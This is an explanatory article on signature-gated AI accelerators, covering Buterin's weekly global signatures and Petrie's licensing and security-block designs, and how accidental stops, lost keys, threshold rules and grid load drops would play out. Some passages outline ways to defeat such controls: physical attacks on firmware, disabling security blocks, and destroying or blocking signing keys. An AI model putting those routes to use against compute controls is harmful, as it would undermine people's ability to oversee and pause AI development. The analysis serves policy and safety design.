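# How signature-gated AI chips could stop by accident: lost keys, deadlocked signers, network cuts and bugs

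## What is signature-gated compute, and what keeps the chips running?

Signature-gated compute is a proposed way to control the hardware used for artificial intelligence. Data centres train and run large AI models on specialised processors called AI accelerators. In a signature-gated system, each accelerator works only while it holds a recent, valid digital signature from one or more designated bodies, called signers. If the signatures stop arriving, the chips halt, wherever they are and whoever owns them. The purpose is to have a way to pause AI development if it becomes dangerous. But the chips would also halt if signatures stopped by accident, for example because someone lost a key, missed a meeting or cut a cable.

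The mechanism uses public-key cryptography. A signer generates two linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to everyone. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a particular message, such as "permission to run, week 41". Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key produced this signature for exactly this message. Changing one character makes the check fail, and forging a signature without the private key would take an infeasible amount of computation. A chip therefore needs only the public key, called its trust anchor because all its checks start from it. The signature can reach the chip by any route, such as a network or a memory stick, because the check does not depend on who delivered it. A signature does not expire by itself, so the chip has to enforce any expiry, using a date or a count.

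### Buterin's weekly signature

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a global version of the idea. He wrote the essay in January, partly to answer critics who thought that dangerous AI might be only a few years away and that building defensive technology would not be enough. His first choice of regulation is legal liability for harm. He would support the hardware scheme if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular".

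Under Buterin's proposal, industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it gets three out of three signatures once a week from major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with a military. The signatures would be "device-independent", meaning that one set would work for every gated chip in the world, so in practice nobody could authorize one device without authorizing all the others. This makes them global signatures, unlike per-chip licences, which each work on only one chip. Buterin suggests that chips could also require a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would presumably keep signers from giving them privately to favoured users. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical period.

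A gated chip either runs or stops completely, so the 1–10% of computing power that would remain during a pause comes from chips outside the scheme. Buterin accepts that remainder to avoid putting kill switches in laptops, and he expects the nuisance of getting online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them. Accelerators sold before the scheme began would presumably also stay outside it, so reaching the 90–99% target would take years of replacing old hardware.

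He wants the all-or-nothing property because he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and that governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules. A global signature leaves no technical room for the exceptions that can be added one by one to a legal shutdown order. He also calls the scheme a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. In the essay, he does not name the three bodies, explain how they would decide on a pause, or specify how long a chip may run after a week without a signature.

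### Licences for single chips

Two more detailed designs work chip by chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (James Petrie, 2024) develops a minimal version of "offline licensing", which earlier researchers had proposed to keep smuggled chips from working. A regulator issues a licence for one named chip. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the processor's internal clock. Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, enough to run for a little under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

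When the chip starts up, or when its allowance reaches zero, its firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) looks in protected memory for an unused licence. The firmware checks that the identity matches, that the serial number is higher than any already used, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the signature is valid under the regulator's public key. If all these checks pass, the chip records the serial number, adds the cycles to a meter and computes normally while the meter runs down. Without a valid licence, it reports an error and computes nothing until one arrives. Petrie chose clock cycles because they are the closest proxy for time in use and every AI chip can count them. He estimated that existing chips could support the design within a year, since public documentation suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features. He conceded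 that physical attacks could still defeat the design.

To make such attacks harder, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the check into the silicon. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small independent circuits called security blocks, each controlling a function the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. A block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. The authorizer returns a licence valid only for that nonce. The block verifies the licence against a public key that the manufacturer has hardwired into the circuit, then raises its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on and falls by one with each authorized operation. Whenever it is zero, the block halts the logic it controls. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would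 have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuitry around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would occupy about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100.

These schemes differ greatly in how much each signature authorizes and in how much work it takes to supply the signatures. Buterin's scheme needs three signatures a week for the whole world. For security blocks, Petrie's working assumptions of a million chips, a thousand blocks on each and two licences per block per day imply two billion licences a day. A committee that keeps its keys in a safe could not issue that many, so an automated service would have to, and its keys would have to be available around the clock.

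The schemes also differ in whether chips would stop together. If chips tie a global signature to calendar dates, it lapses for all of them at the same moment. A meter of clock cycles starts from each chip's own last licence, and a count of operations falls faster on a busy chip than on an idle one, so in a shortage of licences the chips in a fleet would stop at different times. Buterin does not explain how a chip would measure the week, or how it would reject last week's signature. A week number that must always rise, like Petrie's serial numbers, could probably be used to reject old signatures. A separate nonce for each chip cannot, because one signature has to serve all chips.

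### One week, from the meeting to the timer

Petrie describes the chip's side of the cycle in detail. Nobody has published a similarly detailed account of the signers' side of Buterin's scheme, so the description below assumes ordinary practice for valuable keys. Each signer keeps its private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing the key, and uses the key only in a key ceremony, a scheduled, witnessed procedure.

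Suppose the ceremonies take place every Monday. First, the responsible officials of the three bodies have to meet, with the authority to sign. A body may have no quorum that day, no budget, or a dispute about its mandate. Next, the custodians unlock the keys, typically with several cards or passwords that different people hold. A custodian may be missing, a safe may jam, or the HSM may be dead and its backup unreadable. The HSM then signs the message for the coming week. If the message has the wrong week number or a misplaced field, the signature is mathematically valid but the chips can't use it.

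Somebody now has to gather the three signatures and publish them, and the website or blockchain that carries them may be down. Data-centre operators then fetch the signatures and pass them to their machines. A cut cable, a misconfigured firewall or a fault in the operator's distribution software can stop the signatures from reaching the chips, and a site that keeps its chips off the internet for security needs a person or device to carry the signatures across. Finally, the chip verifies the signatures and resets its timer. A firmware bug can make it reject good signatures, or a faulty clock can make it treat fresh ones as stale.

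In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current allowance, even if it has passed every check. The 2024 version lets the chip restart from another licence if one is stored in its memory. In the other design, a security block has to send out a new nonce and wait for the answer, so a data centre recovering from a blackout would need a working connection to the authorizer before it could compute at all.

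How many chips stop depends on which step fails. If the meeting, the ceremony, the signing or the central publication fails, no gated chip gets its signature. A delivery failure affects a site, a company or perhaps a country. A bug in verification stops the chips that share the faulty firmware or circuit, which could be most of them in a market with few suppliers.

The effect of a late signature depends on three durations. The signing interval (T) is the time between scheduled signatures. The validity period (V) is how long a signature counts after it is issued. The grace period (G) is how long a chip keeps running after its last signature expires. If the signers sign every Monday at noon, signatures are valid for ten days and the grace period is two days, a chip that gets no further signature stops at noon on Saturday of the following week. The next Monday's signature can therefore come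 up to five days late without harm. Buterin specifies only the weekly interval. On the strictest reading, signatures are valid for exactly a week with no grace period, so a signature that comes an hour late stops every gated chip in the world for an hour. Longer validity or grace periods allow later signatures, but they also delay a pause that the signers intend.

A threshold written m-of-n means that m of the n signers must sign. Under Buterin's 3-of-3, one absent signer stops all the chips. Under 2-of-3, the chips could keep running if any one signer were absent, but two signers would have to withhold their signatures to cause a pause. Petrie mentions requiring several regulators, or a fraction such as two thirds of them, to sign each licence, mainly to defend against a stolen key.

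### Why silence means stop

Chips that stop by default could stop by accident. Petrie's reason for building them this way is that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and not connected to the internet. A stop order, which is a signed message telling chips to halt at once, affects only the chips that receive it, so an owner who wants to carry on can unplug the network cable. With a signature gate, unplugging the cable cuts off the signatures the chip needs to keep running, so the owner has every reason to get the next one in.

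Engineers say a device "fails closed" if it stops when it cannot complete its check, and "fails open" if it keeps running. If a gate failed open, anyone could defeat it by cutting the connection. A gate that fails closed prevents this, but it stops an honest owner's chips as well as a smuggler's when the connection breaks.

This argument is strong for stolen and hidden chips but much weaker for others. Petrie himself calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way of governing compute. A government that knows where a data centre is can cut its electricity or order the operator to shut it down, without any cryptography. For known sites, the argument has to rest on Buterin's point that governments might exempt the machines they care about most. The value of gating therefore depends largely on how much of the computing power that matters in a crisis would be hidden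 or held by a government unwilling to stop. If very little would be, the world would be exposing all its gated chips to accidental shutdown in order to reach a few.

In a decided pause, the signers deliberately withhold the next signature, following whatever procedure their agreement sets. An accidental stop is one that no such decision caused. The chip's permission runs out the same way in both cases, so an operator would need outside information to learn which had happened. A refusal by only one signer is harder to classify. Under a 3-of-3 rule, it halts every chip even if the other two signers want them running, and whether that counts as the system working or failing depends on rules that nobody has written.

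### Where things stood in late 2026

There is no public evidence that any AI chip on sale halts when an outside body stops signing. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September 2026, an accelerator that needs an operating licence was still a proposal, made in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Versions of the underlying technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to circumvent them. Nvidia has introduced tracking, which falls far short of making a chip's operation depend on a signature. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the company would require certain cloud customers outside the United States to adopt software that can show where its processors are.

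The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on chip hardware, also concerns smuggling. Its first text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from 15 May 2025, and House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 26 March 2026. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), exporters might have to adopt on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. In June the bill's sponsor offered a version for the annual defence bill, and its wording suggests that it would not require signature gating. That version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), does not direct the commerce secretary to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and its requirements do not apply to chips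 inside the United States. Unnamed people told Eastland that by early December congressional leaders had cleared the measure for the final defence package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the package or released its text, so the June wording may not survive.

Other bills deal with shutdown powers, and they address the developer of an AI system rather than the maker of the chip:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would oblige developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, as Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced on 23 July. After certain incidents the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted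 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee.
- Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. On 16 September another senator's objection blocked his attempt to fast-track it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A House member introduced a bill of the same name on 24 September, as ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* notes.
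- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). One of its two lead authors was rewriting it in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported.

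As their sponsors and the press describe them, all of these bills leave AI systems running until somebody acts, whereas a signature gate stops the chips unless signers keep approving them. None of the bills would create the international signers that Buterin's version needs.

### The claim of little harm

Buterin writes that until a critical moment comes, "merely having the capability to soft-pause would cause little harm to developers." He gives no calculation, but a developer whose chips receive a valid signature every week loses almost nothing. Petrie similarly expects offline licensing to require only occasional reporting and licence entry, most of which could be automated. He is more guarded in his later paper, where he acknowledges that flaws in security blocks could prevent legitimate use, though he thinks the usual techniques for verifying chip components can limit this risk.

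The claim holds only if the signatures arrive. Three signers each signing weekly produce 156 signatures a year, and under 3-of-3 with no grace period, every one must be on time. Suppose, for illustration, that each signature independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being late. The chance of at least one worldwide stop would then be about 14% in a year and a little over half in five years. A grace period would absorb many of those delays, but it would not help if a key were permanently lost.

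## What would an unplanned worldwide stop do?

Users of AI services would notice first. Accelerators in data centres compute chatbots' answers, so people would get error messages within seconds of the expiry. AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks for firms would halt partway, perhaps after paying a supplier but before recording the payment. Training runs and scientific simulations on gated chips would stop at the same moment, although few outsiders would notice a delay of a few hours.

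Cloud companies normally deal with a failed data centre by moving its work to another, which is possible because sites usually fail separately. If a global signature lapsed, the spare sites would be down too. Only chips outside the scheme, mainly older accelerators and consumer hardware, could take over. They could probably absorb much of the work in the scheme's first years, but the closer the scheme came to Buterin's 90–99% target, the less spare capacity would remain.

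The risk to hospitals and transport is harder to establish. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post written to oppose kill switches, lists CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar tracking, city traffic management and self-driving cars among the uses of the company's graphics processors (GPUs). The list also includes supercomputers, game consoles and casino machines. Of these, supercomputers are the most likely to be gated. A processor inside a scanner or a car is not industrial-scale AI hardware, so Buterin's scheme would presumably not cover it. A hospital that sent its scans to a data centre for AI analysis would lose the analysis, but the scanner would keep working. NVIDIA does not say how many hospitals or transport systems depend on data centres in this way.

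Armed forces would lose whatever they ran on gated chips, since Buterin wants no military exemption. During a crisis, commanders would have to work out quickly whether their rivals' chips had stopped too.

### The cost of a day

The price of the idle equipment gives a rough figure for the owners' loss. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that running all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, including cooling and other overhead. Epoch usually assumes that a site needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment alone, which leaves 21 to 25 GW for the equipment.

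Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, a very large data centre in Memphis, will cost $58 billion once complete, with 1,531 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At this price, the world's stock would have cost between $810 billion and $950 billion. Each idle day would waste $450–520 million if the stock lasts five years, or $740–870 million if it lasts only three.

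This calculation assumes that all of those chips are gated and would otherwise have been in use, and that the price of one new site also applies to older ones. Including chips sold in 2026 would raise the total. The total also leaves out the owners' lost profits and, more importantly, their customers' losses.

Customers' losses from an outage can be far larger than the cost of idle machines. On 19 July 2024, for example, the security software company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the failure disrupted flights and closed businesses because of the kinds of enterprises that used the software. According to TMTPost's *CrowdStrike CEO Says 97% of Sensors Affected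 by Outage Back Online*, Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, put the damage to Fortune 500 companies at $5.4 billion. If each computer had cost $1,000 and would last five years, leaving all 8.5 million idle for ten days would have wasted less than $50 million, under a hundredth of Parametrix's estimate.

The ratio for AI chips would probably be much lower, because the chips are expensive and some of their work, such as training, can wait. But if customers lost even ten times as much as the equipment's owners, a one-day stop would cost about $5 billion. The ratio would presumably rise as firms gave AI agents more of their staff's work.

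### Gigawatts lost in one second

A sudden stop could also destabilize electricity grids. A grid stores very little energy, so its generators have to match demand from moment to moment. When a large load vanishes, the generators briefly keep producing the same power, and the surplus makes them spin faster. This raises the grid's frequency above its normal level, which is 60 hertz in North America. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, warns in *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) that these swings can make more equipment disconnect and cause wider outages.

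Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they have much less experience of losing that much demand. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), examines an early case from 10 July 2024. At about 7 pm, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed. Automatic switches tried to reconnect the line, and each attempt caused another fault. There were six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during them.

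Nearby data centres' own equipment switched them to backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Some sites had controls that counted the voltage dips. Typically after three dips within a minute, these controls moved the site to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal, so operators had to take equipment out of service to bring it down. NERC found no serious harm, but warned that the risk would increase as such losses grew.

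The drops did grow. NERC counted two above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many above 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. An opinion article in Utility Dive lists four in Ireland, rising from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025.

The largest loss of data-centre load in Virginia came on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid there and in neighbouring states, a mechanical failure took a line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's system fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. The grid suffered no significant reliability problems, although *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) notes that the frequency spike spread across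 the Eastern Interconnection, the linked grid covering most of eastern North America, and that recovery took longer than usual.

All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 30 GW if they ran flat out, which is 20 times the load lost in July 2024 and about eight times that lost in July 2026. A missed signature would remove less than this from any one grid, because the chips are spread over many separate grids. The chips themselves account for about 12 GW of the total. They would stop first, though even a halted chip draws some power, and cooling would fall off more slowly. If a third of the chips were on the Eastern Interconnection, stopping them would remove up to 4 GW almost at once, roughly as much as in July 2026, and up to 10 GW if everything around them shut down too. Operators might cope with the first drop on hardware sold by 2025, but the margin would shrink as the number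 of chips grew. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the biggest site it tracked in November, in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW of computing equipment, and projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

Texas can safely lose less load because its grid is smaller. *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), by the grid operator ERCOT, gives 3,200 MW as the most load the grid can lose without endangering stable frequency. Four groups of large customers could each exceed that limit if they used all the power approved for them, although each was still below it in June. ERCOT may restrict a group that comes too close. Restricting each group separately would not be enough if a global signature went missing, because the gated sites in all four would stop together. Some data centres planned in Texas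 could exceed the limit alone, since they may use more than 4,000 MW each, according to E&E News' *Texas takes aim at threat of ‘cascading’ outages*.

Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that generators already running at their minimum cannot reduce output when load disappears. Generators are most likely to be at their minimum when demand is low, for example on a mild night, and a signature that expires everywhere at once will expire at night in some part of the world. Savalia also blames the Virginia events partly on designs that companies copied from one campus to the next, which made thousands of devices react alike. A global signature would give every gated site the same trigger, even if their owners had built them differently.

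### Rules written for other causes

American regulators have begun to deal with sudden drops in data-centre load. In September 2025 NERC issued an alert recommending better practices, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. In May 2026 it issued a more urgent alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which sets out seven actions. Companies had to report their progress, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the problem is urgent because the reductions happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses". In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the American transmission grid, ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable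 standards by the end of 2026.

Much of this work concerns "ride-through", the ability of a site to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Texas has required it of many large computing sites since 1 August 2026, and PJM expects national requirements in 2027. Ride-through would not prevent the drop in demand after a missed signature, because a data centre could stay connected, as the rule requires, while its chips stopped drawing power. Better ride-through might still prevent a second wave of disconnections like the one in Virginia, where a rise in voltage caused more sites to disconnect.

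Two other requests in NERC's May alert are more relevant. NERC asks planners to find out how fast each site's demand can rise and fall, and to identify credible events in which the combined loss of computing load would exceed their planning limits. If signature gating were in use, an expired global signature would be an obvious event to study. It would be more predictable than a lightning strike, because the expiry time is known. If signers announced early that a signature would be late, grid operators could prepare.

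### Starting again

Once the missing signature appeared, every chip that received it could resume. If they all did so at once, the sudden return of load would also be dangerous. According to NERC's review of the 2024 event, how fast load returns matters as much as how fast generators change their output. In that event, about 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours and then reconnected without significant trouble. After a worldwide stop, data centres would have to agree with their grid operators on the order and rate of reconnection, so some chips would sit idle even after they had permission to run.

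Training runs would probably lose little finished work. A large run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the other data needed to continue. If the chips halt without warning, engineers can reload the last checkpoint and repeat whatever came after it. With hourly checkpoints, they would repeat half an hour of computing on average, whereas a day-long stop would itself lose 24 hours. Restarting also takes time, because the thousands of machines in a run must read very large files from shared storage at once, and any that fail to start need repair or replacement.

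As chips came back, AI services would receive a surge of requests. Programs commonly retry after an error, and hours of failure would leave a backlog of work from people and agents. If a service accepted all of it with only a tenth of its chips running, those chips could become overloaded and respond too late, causing still more retries. Operators can limit the number of requests they accept, but then some customers wait longer.

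Getting permission to restart would be easy under Buterin's scheme, since anyone can copy the global signatures. Petrie's security blocks would be much harder to restart. In normal operation, they would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If all one billion blocks had run out and each needed one licence within an hour, the authorizer would have to issue about 278,000 a second, 12 times its usual rate. With no spare capacity, it would need half a day to issue them all.

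CrowdStrike's recovery shows how long a restart can take when machines need attention one by one. The company withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix computers that had already crashed. According to TechTarget, someone had to restart each one manually in safe mode, a stripped-down way of running Windows, and remove the faulty file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of its Windows sensors online, the programs it installs on customers' machines, was back to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages make the recovery look faster than it was because they include machines that never crashed.

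A missed signature should be quicker to fix than the CrowdStrike outage, provided that the chips wait for a new signature and accept it when it arrives. But fewer machines would escape the stop. Windows computers that were offline during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike's faulty update was available avoided it, whereas a gated chip that is offline still stops when its permission runs out.

### An accident and a planned pause

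A planned pause would last far longer than most accidental stops (one to two years in Buterin's proposal), so its total economic cost would be much higher. But signers could announce the date in advance, which would give operators time to save checkpoints, finish or hand over what their agents were doing, and move essential services to chips outside the scheme. Operators could also reduce their power use over several hours, coordinating with grid operators. In its May alert, NERC already asked grid operators to set up direct communication with large computing sites for planned and emergency conditions.

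How long operators have to prepare for an accidental stop depends on its cause and on how open the signers are about the problem. If a signature is late and the chips have a grace period of several days, operators can prepare much as they would for a planned pause. They cannot prepare if the chips stop without a grace period or if the signers tell operators of the problem only at the last minute. Operators would also not know how long the stop would last. A hospital or a bank might wait out a two-hour interruption, but it would need to call in staff or find another supplier for one that lasted a month.

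If the signers fear that somebody is close to training a dangerous model, a week's notice of a deliberate pause would give that developer a week to finish it. The signers might therefore stop the chips without warning, and power demand would drop and work would be interrupted as abruptly as in an accident. So even if accidents were very rare, the grid and the operators would need to be able to survive a sudden stop before anyone could safely use the scheme in an emergency. Staggered expiry times or reduced-speed modes could reduce the disruption.

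## What happens if signing keys are lost or out of reach?

A signer can lose its private key permanently if a fire, a failed device or a careless deletion destroys every copy. The key can also still exist but be out of reach, because a safe has jammed or the people who unlock it cannot travel. In that case, the chips stop until somebody gets to the key. If the key was destroyed, they stop until they can be made to trust a different one, which some chip designs do not allow.

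Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a signer has lost its key or is refusing to sign. A signer can prove that it has its key by signing a test message, but it can't prove that it has lost it. Under a 3-of-3 rule, one lost key would stop every gated chip in the world, and some governments would probably suspect the signer that reported the loss of choosing to impose a pause by itself.

### Keys destroyed for good

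Nobody can work out a private key from its public key, so a lost private key cannot be recovered. If the chips store the public key in memory that the manufacturer can update, the manufacturer may be able to install a new one, but a software update cannot change a public key that is part of the circuit.

Petrie chose a hardwired key for his security blocks because a key written after manufacture could be the wrong one, by mistake or on purpose. But if the authorizer loses the private key, each block uses up its remaining allowance, halts and rejects every later licence, leaving the chip intact but unusable.

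The owners would have to replace their chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that the data centres needed for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would have cost $810–950 billion. The buildings and cooling would survive, but the accelerators account for much of that cost. Replacement would also be slow. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months, or grows by about 7% a month. If output stayed constant, factories would need about 14 months to replace the whole stock, even if they could change the key without delaying production. That is about as long as the one-to-two-year pause Buterin has in mind, but nobody could end it early.

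Petrie treats this as a form of attack, which he calls authorization key deletion: someone who permanently destroyed all the keys used to generate licences would permanently disable the chips. He recommends three countermeasures, all of which would also help against accidents:

- Several encrypted backups in different parts of the world would protect against a fire or a failed device. But custodians must also preserve whatever decrypts the backups, and every extra copy gives a thief another target.
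- Certified HSMs would store and use the keys. They are better protection against theft than against loss, because many models erase their keys when their sensors detect tampering, and a false alarm has the same effect.
- Strong physical access controls at every site would keep outsiders away from the keys. They would do less to stop a custodian whose job is to handle them.

A government with a large stock of ungated chips might attack the keys to gain on rivals whose gated chips would stop working. Someone who wanted to end AI development could destroy the keys while the chips were off, making a temporary pause permanent. A saboteur who wanted a short stop would only need to block access to the keys until the chips stopped.

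Petrie's suggestions for defending against theft and code-breaking include separate keys for different batches of chips. Losing one key would then disable only one batch. In a global scheme, however, separate keys would also let signers approve some batches and not others, which is the kind of exception Buterin wants the global signature to rule out.

Petrie also suggests combining several kinds of security block on each chip, in case someone breaks one of the cryptographic methods. Some blocks would share a secret with the authorizer instead of using a public key. Since a fault in any part of a chip makes its computation wrong, the chip would need valid licences for every kind of block. Losing the keys for any one kind would disable the chip, so this defence also gives the authorizer more keys that it must keep safe.

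### An election that nobody could decrypt

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost a key it needed to decrypt the result of its election for directors and officers. The election used Helios, an electronic voting system whose results can be checked cryptographically (IACR, 2025). Three members of the election committee served as trustees. Each held part of the key material, and Helios could not produce the result without a contribution from all three.

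The association said this arrangement kept any two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes (announcement reproduced in Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*). The arrangement also let any one trustee make the election fail. One trustee "irretrievably lost" a private key through what the association called an honest human mistake, so nobody could decrypt the votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

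The association started a new election at once. This time any two of the three trustees could decrypt the results, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). The trustee who had lost the key resigned, NDTV reported.

These keys decrypted votes instead of signing permissions, but Buterin's 3-of-3 rule has the same weakness. International bodies with professional staff would presumably guard their keys better than a society's election committee, so this case is weak evidence of how often they would lose one. But a loss would be much harder to recover from, because chips with hardwired keys would need replacing, while the association's members could vote again under new keys.

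Even a small annual risk of permanent loss becomes substantial over the life of a chip. If each of three signers independently has a 1% chance per year of losing its key and all its backups, the chance that at least one of them does so within five years is about 14%. Under 3-of-3 with hardwired keys, a single such loss would disable every gated chip. Under 2-of-3, at least two signers would have to lose their keys, and the chance of that within five years is about 0.7%.

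### How many signers can be missing?

The same reasoning applies to signers that only miss a week. Suppose each signer has a 1% chance of missing any week, again independently. Under 3-of-3, the chance that all three sign is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97.03%, so at least one signature is missing in 2.97% of weeks. If the chips have no slack, they stop about one and a half times a year.

Under 2-of-3, the chips stop only if at least two signers miss the same week. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, because there are three possible pairs, and the chance that all three do is 0.01³. Together these come to about 0.03%, or one stop every 65 years. Under 3-of-5, the chips stop only if at least three signers miss the same week, which happens in about 0.001% of weeks.

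These rules make accidental stops rarer, but they also make a deliberate pause harder. The chips only count signatures, so a signer that refuses has the same effect as one that is locked out of its building. The chips stop only when fewer than m of the n signers sign. A rule therefore tolerates n − m absent signers, and a pause needs n − m + 1 refusals.

The last column of the table shows how this affects a pause, assuming that each signer independently has a 50% chance of being willing to refuse in an emergency.

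| Rule | Weeks with too few signatures | Expected accidental stops per year | Refusals needed to pause | Chance of a pause if each signer is 50% likely to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 2.97% | 1.5 | 1 | 88% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.098% | 0.05 | 2 | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.030% | 0.015 | 2 | 50% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.0005 | 3 | 50% |

The last column shows that the difficulty of pausing depends on how many signers there are as well as how many must refuse, though it isn't a forecast, because real signers would talk to each other. Both 4-of-5 and 2-of-3 need two refusals, but 4-of-5 has five signers who could refuse rather than three. 4-of-5 would have about three times as many accidental stops as 2-of-3, but still only about one every 20 years. Compared with 3-of-3, it would avoid nearly all accidental stops and, on these assumptions, lose little of the ability to pause.

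An easy pause can be a disadvantage. People who worry most about a pause coming too late will tend to prefer a rule that needs only a few refusals to sign to trigger one, while people who worry about one government using the switch for leverage will want the rule to require more refusals.

To disable the chips permanently, a saboteur would also have to destroy the keys of n − m + 1 signers, including their backups. That means one signer under 3-of-3 and three under 3-of-5.

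If one signer permanently loses its key under 2-of-3, the chips keep running, but both remaining signers must now sign every week. If each has a 1% chance of missing a given week, accidental stops become about 65 times as frequent, or roughly one a year. Either remaining signer could also impose a pause alone. Under 3-of-5, losing one key leaves 3-of-4, which has a 3% chance of an accidental stop in a year and lets any two signers impose a pause by refusing to sign. If the public keys are hardwired, the lost key can't be replaced for the rest of the chips' lives. Signers would therefore have to treat the first lost key as an emergency, even though users would not have noticed anything.

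### The safe that would not open

The 1% in these calculations is an assumption. The root of the Domain Name System (DNS), the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, is one of the best sources of evidence on how often a careful organization misses a scheduled signature. Digital signatures have protected the root, or top level, of DNS since 2010. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages the root's main signing key, called the key signing key (KSK). Four times a year, people gather at one of two sites in the United States for a key ceremony, where they use the KSK to sign material for a coming quarter.

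The fortieth ceremony was due to start in El Segundo, California, at 21:00 UTC on 12 February 2020. The site had two safes. One held a laptop and two HSMs, and the other held the smart cards that activate the HSMs, each in a deposit box. At least three of the seven card holders had to attend with the keys to their boxes, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the card holders.

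On 11 February, workers were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was retiring the old model. One replacement went smoothly, but on the safe containing the HSMs, the old lock indicated that the combination was correct and the bolt did not retract. That evening, Kim Davies, who headed IANA's services, postponed the ceremony. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) reports that this was the first time in ten years that a ceremony had needed a new date.

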